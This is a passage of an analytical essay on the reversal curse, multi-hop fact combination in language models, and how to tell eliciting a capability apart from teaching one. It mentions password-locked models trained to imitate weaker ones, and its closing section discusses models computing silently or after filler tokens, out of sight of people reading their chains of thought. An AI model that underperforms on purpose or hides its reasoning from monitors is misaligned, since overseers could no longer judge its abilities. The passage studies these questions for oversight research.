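Reversal is a simple test of the third premise because "B is A" is the most immediate consequence of "A is B". A model often fails this test when it answers straight away, but if it can write before answering, it can list possible answers and check each one in the direction it learned.

In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, for example, researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about 120 invented celebrities, then trained it to reason about what it had learned. One question asked who was "the record-breaking free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken", a fact the model had seen only with the name first. The model first considered and rejected Cassidy Hammond, an architect, and Tessa Montgomery, a hoverboard racer. It considered 22 people before reaching Dominic Mullins, whose description matched. It then checked several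 more, including another free-diver with no connection to the Kraken, before settling on Mullins.

Each time, the model started from a name and recalled the description, as in training. It never retrieved a name from a description. During the search, it also considered several people more than once and credited the same detective series to two different people.

We can calculate how the cost grows. Suppose there are N equally likely candidates, and the model checks each at most once and stops at the first match. If it makes no mistakes, it needs (N + 1)/2 checks on average. Now suppose it always recognises the right person but has a probability f of wrongly accepting each wrong one. To find the person in position k, it must first reject k − 1 others, so the probability that it gives the right name, averaged over all positions, is

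P(right) = (1 − (1 − f)ᴺ) / (N × f)

The table assumes that each check takes 25 tokens, roughly as in the example, and that f is 1%. The check and token counts are for a search without mistakes.

| Candidates | Average checks | Average tokens | Probability of the right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 | About 140 | 96% |
| 120 | 60.5 | About 1,500 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 500.5 | About 12,500 | 10% |
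| 1,000,000 | 500,000.5 | About 12.5 million | 0.01% |

Errors therefore become a problem before token use does. A model can make fewer errors by continuing after it finds a match, as this one did, but that uses more tokens.

A model also has to produce the right name before it can check it. The researchers made this easier by training the model to produce random names from the set without a description. In ordinary use, no such training ensures that a model will produce the right name. When asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model that starts with famous actors will soon reach Tom Cruise. But the child of an unknown parent may be equally unknown, and the model might never produce that child's name.

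Without reasoning, the model found none of the missing names, even with 16 attempts. Reasoning brought it well above chance, but its accuracy on a single attempt was still low. Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that written reasoning did not help at all with reversed questions.

Reasoning helped GPT-5 much more with reversed questions, but those questions contained extra details that narrowed the search. The description of the free-diver, by contrast, gave the model no clue about the name.

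### Consequences of two facts

The best defense of the overhang argument is that written reasoning already brings out much of what follows from stored facts. The evidence for this is strong when the task is to combine facts. The same researchers taught the model invented versions of statements such as "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded", then asked questions that required both, such as whether dogs are warm-blooded. After being trained to reason, the model did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt.

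It also transferred the skill to a second set of facts, which the researchers had used to fine-tune the model but not to train its reasoning. The usual alternative, adding inferred statements to the training text, brought no improvement on this second set. As before, the model did well when it could reach the answer through a chain of other facts, but much worse on reversed questions that required it to invert a single fact.

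The third premise is therefore fairly accurate for models that write out their steps, as long as each step recalls a fact in a direction they have learned, but much less accurate for models that answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues' models recalled invented facts almost perfectly but could not combine them without writing out the steps. Newer models combine many real facts without written steps, but Khandelwal and Pavlick's results suggest that a model's knowledge of single facts does not predict how many it can combine.

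The reply also changes the overhang argument, because a model that needs written steps has the ability only when it has time and space to write. That is enough for someone who can wait for a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the model will use a stored fact unprompted in the middle of another task. A model may have stored the fact that a company has a new chief executive and still draft a letter to the old one, because nothing in the task prompted it to check.

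### Which repairs count as elicitation

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes eliciting an ability from creating one by whether training mainly raises the probability of behaviour the model could already reach or extends what it can reach. The type of training does not determine which of these a repair does. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have done on its own, while reinforcement learning may only strengthen what it could already do.

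Safety evaluators use the word "elicitation" more broadly. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists two common methods: prompting a "helpful-only" model, which does not refuse requests, and fine-tuning a model on the particular dangerous task. Fine-tuning makes sense for estimating the worst a model could do, since someone misusing it might fine-tune it too. But success after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model had the ability before.

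One way to tell whether a repair teaches a model or elicits what it already knows is to test the model on facts that the repair did not include. Training on the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" helps a model name her son but does not help it with other families, which suggests that the training taught it something new. Training to reason helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with facts that the training never mentioned, so the facts must already have been in the model, though its method of searching for them may have been partly new.

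The amount of information in the training is another clue to whether a model already had an ability. *Bits That Count* reports that when the ability is already there, a few bits of information, in many cases from a single example, can bring out a large part of the model's best performance. Its measure, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops formally, estimates how much a model learns in training that applies to new cases.

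Choosing one name out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If a model has no usable link from the descriptions to the names, teaching it 1,000 reversed facts therefore takes roughly 10,000 bits, and learning one doesn't make the next easier. By contrast, an instruction to list candidates and check them stays the same length however many facts there are. In this sense, a reversed fact can be new to a model even though it follows from one the model has stored.

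Most known remedies for reversal supply that missing information, either by adding text or by changing what the model has to predict. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes their common aim as exposing models to both directions. Even Ma and colleagues' proposed identity bridge needs specially written statements about each couple.

*LEDOM* (2025) describes a model that reads and writes entirely from right to left. When the text ends with "is the author of Harry Potter", it can supply the name that comes before. The paper says this resolves the reversal curse, but relies on selected examples. Such a model should also have the opposite weakness. If the training text always puts the name first, the model will learn to get from the description to the name, but not the reverse.

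The table compares the repairs. The row for prompts assumes that the model answers at once.

| Repair | What it takes | Reversed facts | Combined facts | Elicitation or teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A few words | Little help unless the prompt contains the fact or the answer | Filler tokens or a repeated question help some strong models | Elicitation, unless the prompt supplies the facts |
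| Written steps | Extra tokens for every answer | Work if the model thinks of the right candidate | Close much of the gap | Elicitation, if the model can already search its memory this way |
| Light fine-tuning on other facts | Tens to hundreds of worked cases | No help with invented celebrities | No help with pairs of invented facts | Elicitation when it works |
| New training data | Text that covers each missing link | Works for the facts it covers | Works for facts practised as the second step | Teaching |
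| New objective | Further training or retraining, sometimes for much longer | Masking helps, by widely varying amounts | Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity failed | Teaching |
| New architecture | A new model, usually trained from the start | Works in small models with redesigned memory | Looping works in small models | Teaching, though a looped model may use each fact more widely |

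Back-patching doesn't fit any of these rows. It changes neither the weights nor the prompt, so the right answers it produces must come from what the model has stored. It is elicitation in the strictest sense. But Biran and colleagues needed to know the answer to tell which pair of layers had worked, so an ability can be present in a model and still be of little practical use.

Researchers also test elicitation methods on abilities they have deliberately hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* uses models trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. This test is useful because the researchers know the ability is there. But such a model has already used the ability, so elicitation only has to make it appear without the password. A model that has never used a certain fact as the second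 step of an inference may have no such ability to elicit. A method that recovers every password-locked ability could therefore still fail to make that fact usable.

### What the gap means for oversight

If models could never combine facts silently, people who read their chains of thought would see every plan that depended on combining them, and a reverse lookup would leave a visible list of candidates. Balesni and colleagues recognise this advantage but warn against relying on it, because their own Llama model sometimes combined an invented fact with a real one silently. GPT-6 Astra can combine much longer chains of facts without writing out the steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered better after a meaningless repeated phrase, so a chain of thought can allow extra computation without showing it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* argues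 that the reasoning that best helps a model remember need not be deductive or even make sense to people. Developers who reward models only for recalling the right answer might therefore improve recall but make the reasoning harder for people to follow.
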